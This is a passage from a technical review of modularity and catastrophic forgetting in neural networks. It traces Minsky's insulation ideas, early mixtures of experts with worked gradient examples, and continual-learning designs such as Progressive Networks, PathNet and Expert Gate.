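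An example with invented numbers shows why. Let $s$ be some property of S, and suppose the heart works best at $s = 2$ and the brain at $s = 6$, with losses of $(s-2)^2$ and $(s-6)^2$. Selection on the total loss leads to $s = 4$, where each organ loses 4 and the total is 8. Moving to $s = 5$ cuts the brain's loss to 1 but raises the heart's to 9, for a total of 10, so selection reverses the change. The animal stays at $s = 4$, although neither organ would lose anything if $s$ could be set separately for each.

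Duplication offers a way out. The machinery that copies genes sometimes makes an extra copy by accident. One copy can then go on doing the original work while the other changes, until the heart's copy reaches 2, the brain's reaches 6 and both losses are zero. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded life stories, Minsky credited the idea to Susumu Ohno and offered it as a reason to think that the Society of Mind was basically correct. That is a lot to conclude from an analogy, since evolution can rely on accidental copies and selection over many generations, whereas a learning system needs some rule for when to make a copy.

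The deadlock also differs slightly from forgetting, because both organs affect survival at once. Forgetting appears if one of them stops mattering for a while. If only the brain mattered for survival over many generations, selection would take $s$ to 6, and the heart's loss would rise from 4 to 16. In the two-task example with two weights, by contrast, one setting of the shared weights solved both tasks, so copies were unnecessary. A system with access only to its current task cannot easily determine which of these situations it is in.

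### Copying a skill, and how much copying costs

Minsky applied the same reasoning to skills. Suppose a system learns a skill C in one context, X, and then uses it in another, Y. If C keeps changing in both, the changes that suit Y may damage performance in X, especially if X depends heavily on C's original details. In the builder, Grasp is the skill, towers are X and arches are Y. Minsky was describing interference between tasks, a year before McCloskey and Cohen published their addition experiment. The remedy is to give Y its own copy of C and let the copy change.

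But if every context has its own copy, and the copies learn different things, the system splits into what Minsky called "incoherent accumulations of non-shareable information". If it learned a better way of holding slippery blocks while building arches, it could not use that method when building towers. Minsky therefore saw insulation as a way to balance connection, not replace it, because too many interactions cause confusion and too much insulation causes incoherence. Two years later, in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) wrote that smart systems need some "Insulationism" to balance their "connectionism", the study of networks that store knowledge in weighted connections.

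Copying whole networks would also take too many resources to do often. Ordinary programming has a more efficient method, which Minsky called virtual copies. A new object inherits everything from an existing one and stores only the differences, so an arch-building Grasp might store its new grip and inherit the rest from the original. Minsky thought researchers knew very little about how to get the same effect in a neural network, and suggested K-lines as one way to record features of a network's state.

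The report does contain a more specific proposal, which Minsky labelled a conjecture. When a network gets stuck, its hidden units with substantial weights are duplicated, and one copy of each is changed enough to develop differently. Copies that have not proved useful are later removed. Unlike Pandemonium's procedure for replacing features, Minsky's rule keeps the original while testing the copy. From 2016 onwards, researchers built networks that copy or add modules as tasks arrive.

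### A forecast about size

Minsky expected larger networks to need more insulation. In the 1988 report, he predicted that interference would get worse with size in a single, highly connected network that had to learn several tasks calling for conflicting kinds of representation.

The report gives a reason to expect this trouble, though it does not derive it from a model. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs, and nobody can recover the separate contributions from the sum. A total of 10 could come from 7 and 3 or from 12 and −2. The more connections each unit has, the harder it is to tell which of them led to a success or an error, and other parts of the system can use the network only as a black box. Minsky had seen a similar problem in SNARC, a learning machine he built as a student to simulate a rat finding its way through a maze. He remembered that larger networks sometimes made it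 perform worse, but one machine with randomly connected units is slight evidence for a general rule.

Minsky presented the forecast as a conjecture, and acknowledged that neural network enthusiasts would disagree and that the question could not yet be settled. By 1990 he was even more cautious, and allowed that homogeneous networks might not fail until they were already large enough for any practical purpose. Later measurements have mostly gone against the forecast, since wider networks have tended to forget less, although Murre's small networks gained nothing from a larger hidden layer. Those measurements concern tasks learned one after another, whereas the forecast covers any network that has to learn conflicting tasks, in whatever order.

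### A theory that nobody built

The main criticism of the Society of Mind is that Minsky never specified it fully and nobody has built it as a whole. Singh, who was sympathetic to the theory, found that few people had tried to implement much of it, despite the book's popularity. One difficulty was that Minsky presented the theory in fragments, at several levels of detail, and scattered the more mechanical parts through the text.

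People built pieces of the Society of Mind. Haase wrote a test bed called NETPLAY for simulating simple societies. Hearn used several of Minsky's components to direct a simulated robot, and later designed a programming language with K-lines as its basic element. An early technique in case-based reasoning also came directly from K-lines. It retrieves the whole record of how a past solution was found, including the failed attempts, and reapplies it. But Singh reports that designers of languages like Hearn's struggled to find high-level descriptions of agencies that they could translate into simple parts like K-lines.

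In the late 1970s, Minsky had answered the demand for detail by arguing that some questions about the overall organisation of a mind are more than matters of implementation. He added that a detailed theory misses the point if it cannot be used to make machines think. He offered his own theory to encourage others to work on those questions, because he thought there were too few sophisticated ideas about the brain to choose from.

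This is a reasonable defence of a broad theory of mind, and the block-building robot had given Minsky reason to distrust methods that were precise but narrow. It is less convincing for forgetting, where the details determine whether insulation works. The theory leaves a designer to decide when a skill needs a second copy, how the system will find the right copy again, and when a layer is good enough to stop learning. Minsky's rule for duplicating hidden units is specific enough to program and test, but he proposed it for networks that had stopped improving, and did not say what it would do for networks that had begun to forget.

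## The first mixtures of experts, 1990 to 1994

Around 1990, researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto used training to determine which module should handle which part of a task, a choice Minsky had left to the designer. In their mixtures of experts, they trained the component networks (the experts) together with the router, which they called a gating network.

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues argued that when a single backpropagation network has to perform different subtasks on different occasions, interference between them will usually make it learn slowly and generalise poorly. If the subtasks had separate experts, an error would change only the router and the experts that handled the case. Robert Jacobs and Geoffrey Hinton had presented this idea at a summer school in 1988. Hampshire and Waibel described a similar system in 1989, but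 they trained each expert on a subtask they had chosen beforehand.

McCloskey and Cohen had studied what happens when one block of training follows another, whereas Jacobs and colleagues mostly studied interference among subtasks whose cases were all present throughout training. A system can do well in one of these settings without doing well in the other.

### "What" and "where"

One of the first tests came from research on vision. In primates, one pathway in the brain identifies objects and another locates them. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, looked for a computational advantage in this arrangement by training networks to do both jobs. Each of the 81 images contained one of nine small patterns in one of nine positions on a grid of 25 cells. In some networks every hidden unit fed both sets of outputs, and in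 others one group of hidden units served "what" and another served "where". The split networks did better only under some conditions, one of which was that both groups had enough units.

Rueckl and colleagues had split their networks by hand. Jacobs, Jordan and Andrew Barto then used the task to test whether a mixture would learn the split. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, repeated the test with an improved training procedure and three experts, which had 36, 18 and no hidden units. The experts received the image and a signal indicating which of the two questions to answer, and the router received only the signal. One of the larger experts always learned "what", and the expert with no hidden units always learned "where", although one large expert could have learned both tasks or the two larger experts could have learned one each.

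That was the most efficient division, because a network can solve this version of the "where" task with weighted sums of the inputs alone. *Discovering Structure-Function Relationships in a Competitive Modular Connectionist Architecture* reports the same tendency for networks to win the tasks that suit their structure. These results support specialisation more firmly than Minsky's recollections of the block-building robot do. But the signal gave the router the task label, so the router only had to learn which expert to use for each label.

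Dividing the two tasks may not help under every training method. Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, evolved simulated populations of 100 networks, selecting those that learned "what" and "where" fastest. Earlier simulations had favoured separate hidden units when training minimised the squared error. When the error measure could evolve too, it became cross-entropy, which is better suited to classification, and the winning networks shared all their hidden units between the tasks. With squared error, an output unit that is completely wrong gets almost no correction, so a network recovers slowly when training on one task pushes the other's outputs far off. Cross-entropy removes this problem, and the networks could then benefit from more connections.

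Separate units again did better when Bullinaria limited the networks to at most half of the possible connections. On a different pair of classification tasks, they did better regardless of the number of connections. Bullinaria concluded that the value of modularity depends on the problem, but could offer no general rule for predicting it.

### From a shared error to competing experts

The early mixtures averaged the experts' outputs and penalised the error of the average. Let $d$ be the target, $o_i$ the output of expert $i$, and $p_i$ its share, with the shares adding up to 1. The blended loss is

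$$E_{\text{blend}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d - \sum_i p_i o_i\Big)^2.$$

Jacobs and colleagues wrote this loss without the ½, which only changes the scale. To reduce the loss, training changes each expert's output in proportion to $p_i\,(d - \sum_j p_j o_j)$, so the change to each expert depends on what all the others do.

Suppose the target is 2, the two experts output 1.5 and −1, and their shares are equal. The average is 0.25, which is 1.75 too low, so each expert gets an upward push of 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875, even though expert 1 was much closer to the target. If the shares stay equal, training ends with outputs of 3.25 and 0.75. Their average is 2, but expert 1 is now further from the target than it was at the start.

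This solution is fragile because each expert compensates for the other's error. If later training on other cases moves expert 2's output from 0.75 to 0, the average drops to 1.625, even though expert 1 has not changed. The coupling can also push an expert away from the target. If expert 2 had started at 4, the average would have been 2.75, and training would have lowered expert 1's output from 1.5, which was already below the target.

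Jacobs and colleagues wanted the experts to compete, so they changed the loss. One version penalises the average squared error that would result if the router picked a single expert at random, with probabilities equal to the shares. Each expert then has to produce the whole answer, and the push on it is $p_i(d - o_i)$, with the same factor of ½ as before. This push always points towards the target, but in the example it is 0.25 for expert 1 and 1.5 for expert 2, so the expert that fits the case best learns it most slowly.

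The version they used in their experiments was

$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i \, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - o_i \rVert^2},$$

where the double bars give the distance between target and output when these are lists of numbers. Each expert's output is the centre of a bell curve, and the loss is low when the weighted curves give the target a high probability. The push on expert $i$ becomes $h_i(d - o_i)$, where

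$$h_i = \frac{p_i \, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - o_i \rVert^2}}{\sum_j p_j \, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - o_j \rVert^2}}$$

is the expert's responsibility for the case, a revised share that takes into account how well each expert did. In the example, the exponential is about 0.882 for expert 1 and 0.011 for expert 2, which gives responsibilities of 0.988 and 0.012.

| Loss | Push on expert 1 (output 1.5) | Push on expert 2 (output −1) |
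|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Average of separate errors | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Competitive | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Expert 1 now does nearly all the learning. The gradient for expert 2 is less than a twentieth of what it was under the blended loss, so expert 2 keeps most of what it learned from other cases.

The router learns from the same comparison. It computes a score $x_i$ for each expert and converts the scores into shares with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{x_i}/\sum_j e^{x_j}$. The adjustment to each score is $h_i - p_i$, the expert's responsibility minus its current share, which here is +0.488 for expert 1 and −0.488 for expert 2. If both scores start at zero and change by these amounts, the shares move from 0.5 each to about 0.73 and 0.27. The next similar case then gives expert 1 an even larger push relative to expert 2, so a small initial advantage can grow into a specialisation.

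The responsibilities depend on the target, which is available only during training. After training, the router has to predict from its own input which expert will do well, so the choice of that input matters a great deal.

### Four vowels, then ten

Jacobs and colleagues tested the competitive loss on recordings of 75 men, women and children saying four vowels, roughly those in "heed", "hid", "hod" and "had". The inputs were the frequencies of the first two formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract. The first two vowels overlap on these measurements, as do the last two. Each expert could only draw a straight line between classes. The researchers compared mixtures of four or eight experts with ordinary networks of 6 or 12 hidden units, which had roughly as many weights. They trained on 50 speakers, tested on the other 25, and ran each system 25 times.

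The mixtures reached the required training error in about half as many passes through the data as the ordinary networks. The mixture of four experts needed 1,124 passes on average and the mixture of eight needed 1,083, compared with 2,209 for the smaller ordinary network and 2,435 for the larger one. All four systems had the same accuracy, 88% on the training speakers and 90% on the new ones.

At first the router gave the experts equal shares of the work, and they all moved towards the best single line for all four vowels. Then small differences between them grew, and they specialised. In one run with eight experts, one learned to distinguish "heed" from "hid", two shared the slightly curved boundary between "hod" and "had", and the router gave the other five almost no share of any example. Only two or three experts remained active in each run.

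The mixtures were more accurate than the single network on a harder version of the task. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, used 1,494 recordings of ten vowels from the same 75 speakers. The single network received the formants together with any extra information about the speaker. In the mixture, the experts received only the formants and the router received only the extra information. When there was no extra information, both received the formants. Most of the mixtures had ten experts with 25 hidden units each, but the one without extra information had 20 smaller experts. The table gives the error rates on speakers who were not in the training set.

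| Extra information | Mixture | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| Man, woman or child | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| The speaker's range of formant frequencies | 12.8% | 16.2% |
| Both of these | 6.2% | 16.1% |
| The speaker's identity | 6.4% | not tested |

The mixtures started with more weights than the single networks, about 3,600 against 1,200 in one comparison, but usually used less than half of them once trained. In each of the four direct comparisons, the single network made more errors on its own training data than the mixture made on new speakers, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap either. The single networks had evidently failed to find good solutions, as expected if the vowels and speakers interfered with one another in training. A better training method might have narrowed the gap, as cross-entropy did for the "what" and "where" tasks.

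The largest gap, with both kinds of information, also reflects a difference in training procedure. Nowlan and Hinton first trained three experts with a router whose only input was whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child. They then copied these experts and let the copies specialise further once the router also received the formant range. This is close to Minsky's proposal for copying a skill and letting the copies diverge. Nowlan and Hinton tried various ways to train the single network in similar stages, but this was difficult without modules.

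The router's input also determined how the experts divided the same recordings. When the router received only formants, the division followed tongue position, and one expert handled all four front vowels in every run. When it received the speaker's identity, the division roughly followed the speaker's age and sex. In a typical run, one expert took 84% of the men, another took 87% of the children and 29% of the women, and a third took 43% of the women.

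A mixture trained with speaker identities could also adapt to a new speaker without retraining. Nowlan and Hinton used one recording of each of three vowels to choose the expert that best suited the speaker, then tested that expert on the speaker's other 17 recordings, with an error of 6.4%. Choosing an existing expert changes no weights, so it cannot cause forgetting, but it works only if the new speaker is similar enough to the training speakers for one of the experts to fit.

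### Trees of experts

Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, extended the design to a tree, and published the work in a journal the following year. A router at the top divides the inputs among branches, another router on each branch divides them again, and the experts are at the tips. In a tree with two levels, the output is

$$\mu = \sum_i g_i \sum_j g_{j|i}\, \mu_{ij},$$

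where $g_i$ is the share of branch $i$, $g_{j|i}$ is the share of expert $j$ within that branch, and $\mu_{ij}$ is that expert's output. The experts are linear, and the divisions are soft, so a case near a boundary can draw on experts from both sides.

If the training data came with labels showing which expert should handle each case, fitting the tree would be easy. Fitting each expert would be a separate regression problem, and fitting each router would be a classification problem. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for problems with missing information, estimates the missing labels. The E step uses the current weights to estimate each expert's responsibility for each case. The M step refits each expert to the data, counting each case in proportion to the expert's responsibility for it, and refits the routers to predict the responsibilities. The two steps alternate,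 and no round makes the fit worse.

Jordan and Jacobs tested a tree of 16 experts and 15 routers on a simulated robot arm, training it to predict the accelerations of the arm's four joints from their positions and speeds and the forces applied to them. As with the four vowels, the tree learned faster and more reliably than a backpropagation network with a similar number of weights. The tree needed 35 passes through 15,000 training examples, while the network needed 5,500, and five of the network's ten runs failed to reach a reasonable error. The network's error was slightly lower, at 0.09 compared with 0.10 for the tree, on a scale where always predicting the average acceleration scores 1.

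EM in this form needs the whole data set at every step, so it can't be used for continual learning. Jordan and Jacobs also developed an on-line version that updates the weights after each example. It nearly reached its final error in one pass through the data, but that error was 0.12, compared with 0.08 for on-line backpropagation.

The on-line version is designed to forget old examples, because responsibilities calculated early in training are unreliable. A decay parameter, which started at 0.99, gradually reduces each example's influence. At that value, an example keeps about 37% of its original influence after 100 more examples and almost none after 1,000. The decay applies even to an expert that receives no cases. Its weights don't change, but the recorded evidence for them shrinks, so the next case it handles can change them a lot.

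Jordan and Jacobs raised the parameter towards 1 during training, which suited the robot arm because its behaviour did not change. In a changing environment, the chosen value would set the trade-off between stability and plasticity within each expert, with values near 1 favouring stability.

### When one kind of case stops arriving

In both vowel experiments, every weight update used the whole training set, and the on-line tree made repeated passes through the same examples. These experiments are good evidence that a mixture can reduce interference when all the subtasks stay in the training data. They did not test whether an expert still performs well on its subtask, or whether the router can still select that expert, once that subtask's data are removed from training.

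The competitive loss gives some reason to hope that experts will forget less. Suppose one expert handles "heed" and "hid", another handles "hod" and "had", and the training data suddenly contain only "hod" and "had". If the router already gives the first expert a share close to zero for these vowels, that expert's responsibility is also close to zero, and training barely changes its weights. The expert will keep its skill as long as the router keeps sending the new cases elsewhere. But the router's weights also keep changing, and later research has found that routers can forget.

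An unfamiliar task is a greater danger, because the loss does not depend on what an expert has already learned. Suppose the target for a new input is 3. One experienced expert happens to output 1, another outputs −1, and an unused expert outputs 0. With equal shares, their responsibilities are about 0.92, 0.002 and 0.08. The closest expert gets a push of 1.84, while the unused expert gets only 0.23. Training therefore mostly changes weights that hold an old skill, even though an unused expert is available.

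Real shares may make this worse. In the four-vowel runs, all but two or three experts ended with shares near zero for every case, and an expert with almost no share gets almost no training, however well it might do. If the router has stopped sending cases to the spare experts, they may help as little as the extra hidden units in Murre's networks. The competitive loss encourages experts to specialise, but it does not reserve an empty expert for a new task or protect a full one.

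### Two force fields

In a 1994 study of human movement, Brashers-Krug and colleagues applied a mixture of experts to tasks learned in sequence. People held the handle of a robot arm and moved a cursor to targets on a screen while the robot pushed their hand off course. The push depended on the hand's speed and direction, and people learned to compensate for it with practice. The experimenters then reversed the forces, so people had to learn the opposite compensation.

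In *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, twelve people practised in one force field for about five minutes and then immediately in the opposite one. When they returned to the original field the next day, they had retained significantly less than twelve others who had not practised in the opposite field. Another ten people practised in the original field for 15 minutes, returned a day later for five more, and then practised in the opposite field for 15 minutes. On the third day they did as well in the original field as a control group of nine. The paper acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of extra practice from that of the 24-hour delay.

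To model these results, the researchers used a mixture of four linear experts that calculated the forces needed to guide a simulated arm. In an earlier simulation by Jacobs and Jordan, an arm carried different payloads and the router received a label for each one. That mixture learned faster than a single network and used different experts for light, medium and heavy loads. An ordinary router, which chooses experts from the input, would not have worked for the force-field experiment, because the people in it had no label and the same arm position and speed could occur in either field.

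The researchers solved this by using each expert's responsibility on the last movement as its share for the next. This relies on the field changing rarely. The system makes one large error whenever the field changes, before it has any evidence of the new field, and people seemed to do the same.

One of the four experts had a learning rate ten times higher than the others. When the model learned the two fields in succession, this fast expert adapted to each in turn, and the second field overwrote the first. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen even if the router gives every expert an equal share. Suppose the fast expert outputs 1 after learning the original field, the three slow experts still output 0, and the opposite field requires −1. The fast expert's responsibility is then about 0.07, and each slow expert's is about 0.31. Responsibility times error is about 0.14 for the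 fast expert and 0.31 for each slow one, but the higher learning rate makes the fast expert's output move more than four times as far.

The model stopped forgetting when the researchers added a consolidation phase between the two fields. They held the fast expert fixed, fed it random inputs, and used its outputs as targets for training the slow experts. They then scrambled the fast expert's weights so that it could start over. One slow expert took over the original field, and after a second consolidation phase a different slow expert stored the opposite one. French's 1997 system used a similar kind of replay.

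The model shows that separate experts are not always enough to prevent forgetting, but it isn't a fair test of mixtures in general. The researchers gave one expert a much higher learning rate to reproduce human forgetting as well as retention, and they did not report results for four experts with equal rates. The model's success also depended on running the consolidation phase before the second field arrived.

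Later work has disputed the result in humans. According to *Distinct Haptic Cues Do Not Reduce Interference when Learning to Reach*, Caithness and colleagues found that opposite force fields interfered with each other however long the delay between them. Krakauer and colleagues studied a related task in which the cursor moves at an angle to the hand. They argued that learning becomes resistant to interference, but only after extensive practice, a long enough delay, and periods of normal movement between the tasks.

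## Networks that add modules as tasks arrive, 2016 to 2020

When an unfamiliar case arrives, the competitive loss of the early mixtures mostly trains whichever expert is closest, even if that expert has already learned an earlier task. Between 2016 and 2020, several research groups built networks that give each new task new weights instead. Most of these designs also freeze the old weights, which eliminates one cause of forgetting. But the network grows or uses up its spare capacity, and it still has to find the right module at test time.

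### A new column for every task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task its own network, called a column. They trained the first column on the first task and froze it. For the second task they added a column with random weights, which also received the first column's features through sideways connections. A third column would receive features from both of the others. If $z_{k,\ell}$ is the activity of layer $\ell$ in column $k$, then

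$$z_{k,\ell} = f\Big(A_{k,\ell}\, z_{k,\ell-1} + \sum_{m=1}^{k-1} S_{k,m,\ell}\, z_{m,\ell-1}\Big),$$

where $A$ holds the column's own weights, $S$ holds the sideways weights from column $m$, and $f$ replaces negative values with zero. The first layer has no sideways connections, because every column receives the same input.

This design rules out forgetting. Column 1's output depends only on the input and on its own weights, which no longer change. Column 2's output depends on its own weights, its sideways weights and column 1's features, all of which stay constant once the second task ends. The same is true of each later column, so once task $k$ ends, further training cannot change column $k$'s output for any input. In the table of accuracies, $R_{i,j} = R_{j,j}$ whenever $i \geq j$, so backward transfer and the forgetting score are both zero. This result requires both frozen weights and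 connections that run only from earlier columns to later ones. If column 2 also fed into column 1, training column 2 would change column 1's output even though column 1's weights stayed fixed.

With forgetting ruled out, Rusu and colleagues concentrated on whether old columns help new ones. Their networks learned to play games from rewards, by reinforcement learning. They scored each network by the area under its learning curve, as a percentage of the area for a single column that learned only the target game. The table gives the mean score for each set of games, with the median in brackets.

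| Network | Variants of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column, trained on a first game and then fully retrained on the target | 181% (160%) | 133% (110%) | 235% (112%) |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134% (131%) | 96% (95%) | 185% (108%) |
| Two columns, the first trained and frozen | 209% (169%) | 132% (112%) | 491% (115%) |

The random column added as many weights as a trained one but helped less, so the learned features must have contributed. The comparison with ordinary retraining (fine-tuning) is closer, because the two methods were about equal on Atari and a few very large gains account for the 491% in the mazes. These figures also average the best three of 25 runs. The main advantage of progressive networks was that they transferred about as well as fine-tuning without destroying the old skill.

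### Counting the weights

The sideways connections soon become the largest part of the network. Suppose each column has 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs. Leaving out constant terms, it has 10,000 + 10,000 + 1,000 = 21,000 weights of its own. Each pair of columns adds 10,000 sideways weights into the second hidden layer and 1,000 into the output, or 11,000 in all. There are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs among $K$ columns, so the total is

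$$21{,}000\,K + 11{,}000\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}.$$

| Tasks | Weights within columns | Sideways weights | Total | Sideways share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42,000 | 11,000 | 53,000 | 21% |
| 10 | 210,000 | 495,000 | 705,000 | 70% |
| 100 | 2,100,000 | 54,450,000 | 56,550,000 | 96% |

Going from 10 tasks to 100 multiplies the total by 80. Running the hundredth column also requires computing the hidden features of the other 99. Rusu and colleagues passed the sideways signals through small adapter networks, but each adapter still takes in the features of every earlier column, so the growth remains quadratic. However, they found that larger networks used a smaller proportion of the old features, and suggested pruning the rest.

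Later designs needed fewer weights. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) replaced each sideways matrix with the product of two thin ones. If the thin matrices in the example above are four units wide, the sideways weights per pair fall from 11,000 to 1,240, and the total for 100 tasks falls to about 8.2 million. The number of pairs still grows quadratically, though. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) made the growth linear by giving each new module only the final outputs of the earlier ones, not their hidden features.

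Linear growth can still require many parameters. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) reports that copying a whole image network for each of ten tasks takes 112.0 million parameters, without sideways connections. Its method, which adds smaller specialists when the data are novel enough, needed 28.1 million. A design from 2018 stops the growth by keeping two networks, one for the current task and one for everything learned so far. But *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that moving new knowledge into the permanent network can cause forgetting, so the guarantee against forgetting no longer holds.

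### Evolving a path through a fixed network

*PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) started with a large network and reserved part of it for each task. In the simplest experiment, the network had to tell apart two handwritten digits in very noisy images, and then two others. It had three layers of ten small modules, and a path through it could use up to three modules per layer.

The program began its search for a good path with 64 random ones. It picked two, briefly trained the modules on each, and compared the paths' accuracy. It replaced the worse path with a copy of the better one, occasionally swapping a module at random, and repeated this until a path classified the training images perfectly. Fernando and colleagues froze the modules on the best path, reset all the others to their initial random weights, and began again with 64 new paths for the second task. The new paths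 could run through the frozen modules but not alter them.

PathNet needed 167 rounds on average to learn both tasks, compared with 195 for two separate networks and 229 for a single path that learned one task and then the other. Without the reset, PathNet transferred no better than fine-tuning. On pairs of Atari games, PathNet scored 1.33 times as high on the second game, after learning the first, as a network starting from scratch, compared with 1.16 times for fine-tuning.

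PathNet's margin on the Atari games is less secure than it appears. Fernando and colleagues compared the best runs from each method, but they tried 243 settings for PathNet and only 45 for the alternatives. One pair of games, River Raid followed by Robotank, also produced ratios of 6.86 for PathNet and 4.75 for fine-tuning. Without that pair, the averages fall to about 1.17 and 1.05.

For some maze games, the program could also copy the weights of a useful module into another module in the same layer, which improved learning in some cases.

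PathNet has a fixed number of modules, so it can run out of free ones. In the digit experiment, a path could use up to nine of the 30 modules. Three tasks with nothing in common could therefore freeze 27 of them, leaving a fourth task with one free module per layer. Fernando and colleagues trained on only two tasks in sequence, so they never tested the network near its limit.

### Choosing an expert by reconstruction

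Progressive networks and PathNet both need the task label at test time to select the right column or output layer. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) describes this requirement as a key limitation of methods that separate tasks by their parameters.

*Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) trains an autoencoder alongside each expert and uses the autoencoders to choose an expert at test time. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code, then rebuilds an approximation of the input from that code. One trained on pictures of birds should rebuild birds better than flowers. At test time, every autoencoder rebuilds the image's features, and the system loads the expert whose autoencoder has the lowest error. Each autoencoder trains only on its own task, so the system doesn't have to store old data.

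The autoencoders also determine how a new expert starts. If the new task's autoencoder has an average error of $E_{\text{new}}$ on the new data, and an older one has an error of $E_{\text{old}}$ on the same data, the relatedness of the tasks is

$$1 - \frac{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{new}}}.$$

Errors of 11 and 10, for example, give a relatedness of 0.9. The new expert begins as a copy of the most related earlier model. If the relatedness is above 0.85, training also keeps the copy's answers close to those of the earlier model. In the main experiments, the most related model was always the general image classifier that the system started with, so the experts learned in sequence did not build on one another.

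On three tasks (recognising scenes, birds and flowers), the autoencoders chose the right expert for 99.2% of test images. Expert Gate's average accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 58.2% for a single network that learned the tasks in turn and 68.9% for one trained on all the data together. With six tasks, the autoencoders chose the right expert 97.6% of the time, almost as often as a classifier trained on all six data sets at once (97.8%). Aljundi and colleagues also tried running every expert and taking the most confident answer, which is how Pandemonium's decision demon works. This gave an average accuracy of 48.7% on the six tasks, compared with 67.3% for Expert Gate.

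These results depend on correct routing, which freezing does not guarantee. Let $a_j$ be the accuracy of expert $j$ on the inputs from its task that reach it, and let $q_{T,j}$ be the proportion that reach it after the system has learned $T$ tasks. If inputs sent elsewhere always get a wrong answer, then

$$R_{T,j} = q_{T,j}\,a_j.$$

Freezing the expert protects the answers that make up $a_j$, but $q_{T,j}$ can still fall when the system adds an autoencoder that reconstructs some of the old images better than their own autoencoder does. If $a_j$ is 90% and $q_{T,j}$ drops from 98% to 80%, accuracy falls from about 88% to 72%, even though no old weight has changed. The same thing happened to Pandemonium's R when the weights for P changed.

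Expert Gate can easily route images of birds, cars and flowers because they look very different. Its storage grows with every task, by about 220 MB for the expert and 28 MB for the autoencoder, so a hundred tasks would need about 25 GB, though only one expert has to be in working memory at a time.

### Adding experts without task boundaries

Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, removed the signal that a new task has begun. Their system uses a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model for sorting data into groups when the number of groups is not known in advance. Each expert has a classifier and a second network that estimates how probable an input is, given the data the expert has learned from.

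For each training example with input $x$ and label $y$, the system gives expert $k$ the score

$$N_k\; p_k(y \mid x)\; p_k(x),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of examples the expert has handled, and the two probabilities come from its two networks. A possible new expert gets the score $\alpha\, p_0(y \mid x)\, p_0(x)$. Its probabilities come from untrained networks, and $\alpha$ sets how readily the system adds experts.

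Suppose two experts have handled 600 and 400 examples, $\alpha$ is 10, and the untrained networks give every example a combined probability of 0.01. The new expert's score is then 0.1 for every example. For a familiar example, the old experts might give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.001, for scores of 120 and 0.4, so the first expert does almost all the learning. For an unfamiliar one, they might give 0.0001 and 0.00005, for scores of 0.06 and 0.02, so the new expert has the highest score.

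One example is too little to train a network on, so the system stores it in a short-term memory. When the memory is full, at 500 or 1,000 examples in the classification tests, the system pauses and trains a new expert on the stored examples. This method assumes that examples arriving close together belong to the same group.

On the five tasks of Split MNIST, with no task labels in training or testing, the system reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network with replay. The system's accuracy was the same when each task gradually gave way to the next. But the method did use some information about the tasks, because Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha$ so that the system would create five experts for the five tasks. A much lower value produced about three experts and an accuracy of 54%. A much higher one produced about 14 experts and an accuracy of 93.5%, with nearly three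 times as many parameters.

Results were much worse on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, again split into five tasks. Accuracy was 45.2%, barely above replay at 44.0%. The classifiers' average accuracy on their own tasks was 88.2%, both just after learning and at the end, but the system identified the right task only 48.2% of the time. Multiplying the two figures, as in the formula for Expert Gate, gives 42.5%, close to the actual result. The drop from 88.2% to 45.2% came almost entirely from choosing the wrong expert. Lee and colleagues had avoided a trained router because they expected it to forget, but the method they used instead was inaccurate from the start.

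The old experts keep learning from any example the system assigns to them, whereas the columns of a progressive network are frozen. The design therefore doesn't guarantee the stable 88.2% seen in the experiment. New experts also use features from older ones, which reduced the number of parameters by 38% on Split MNIST. If an older expert changes, the features that newer experts rely on can change too.

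### Ten experts frozen by hand

A small recent test separates the effect of having modules from the effect of freezing them. In *The Neural Division of Labor*, Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026) built a digit classifier with a shared first stage and a separate expert for each of the ten digits, with no connections between the experts. They trained it on the lower digits and then on the rest, trying eight places to divide the sequence. Before the second phase, they froze the experts for the old digits by hand.

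Accuracy after the second phase was 80–90%, compared with 20–30% for an ordinary dense network. In one version, the digits 0 to 8 came first and 9 came last. When the old experts were left unfrozen in this version, accuracy on the old digits fell to about 40%, so separate experts were not enough without freezing. The dense network had no frozen weights, so the main comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the modules alone would produce.

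Replay also contributed. During the second phase, all the networks trained on substitutes for the old images, made by averaging each digit's training images and adding noise. The experts for new digits presumably needed these substitutes to learn not to respond to old digits, since the network chooses the digit whose output is most active. When Bazhenov and colleagues added the digits from 2 to 9 one at a time, the modular network did much worse, even with frozen experts. The paper gives its final accuracy as 54% in the text and about 40% in a figure caption. The dense network ended near 10%, which is chance.

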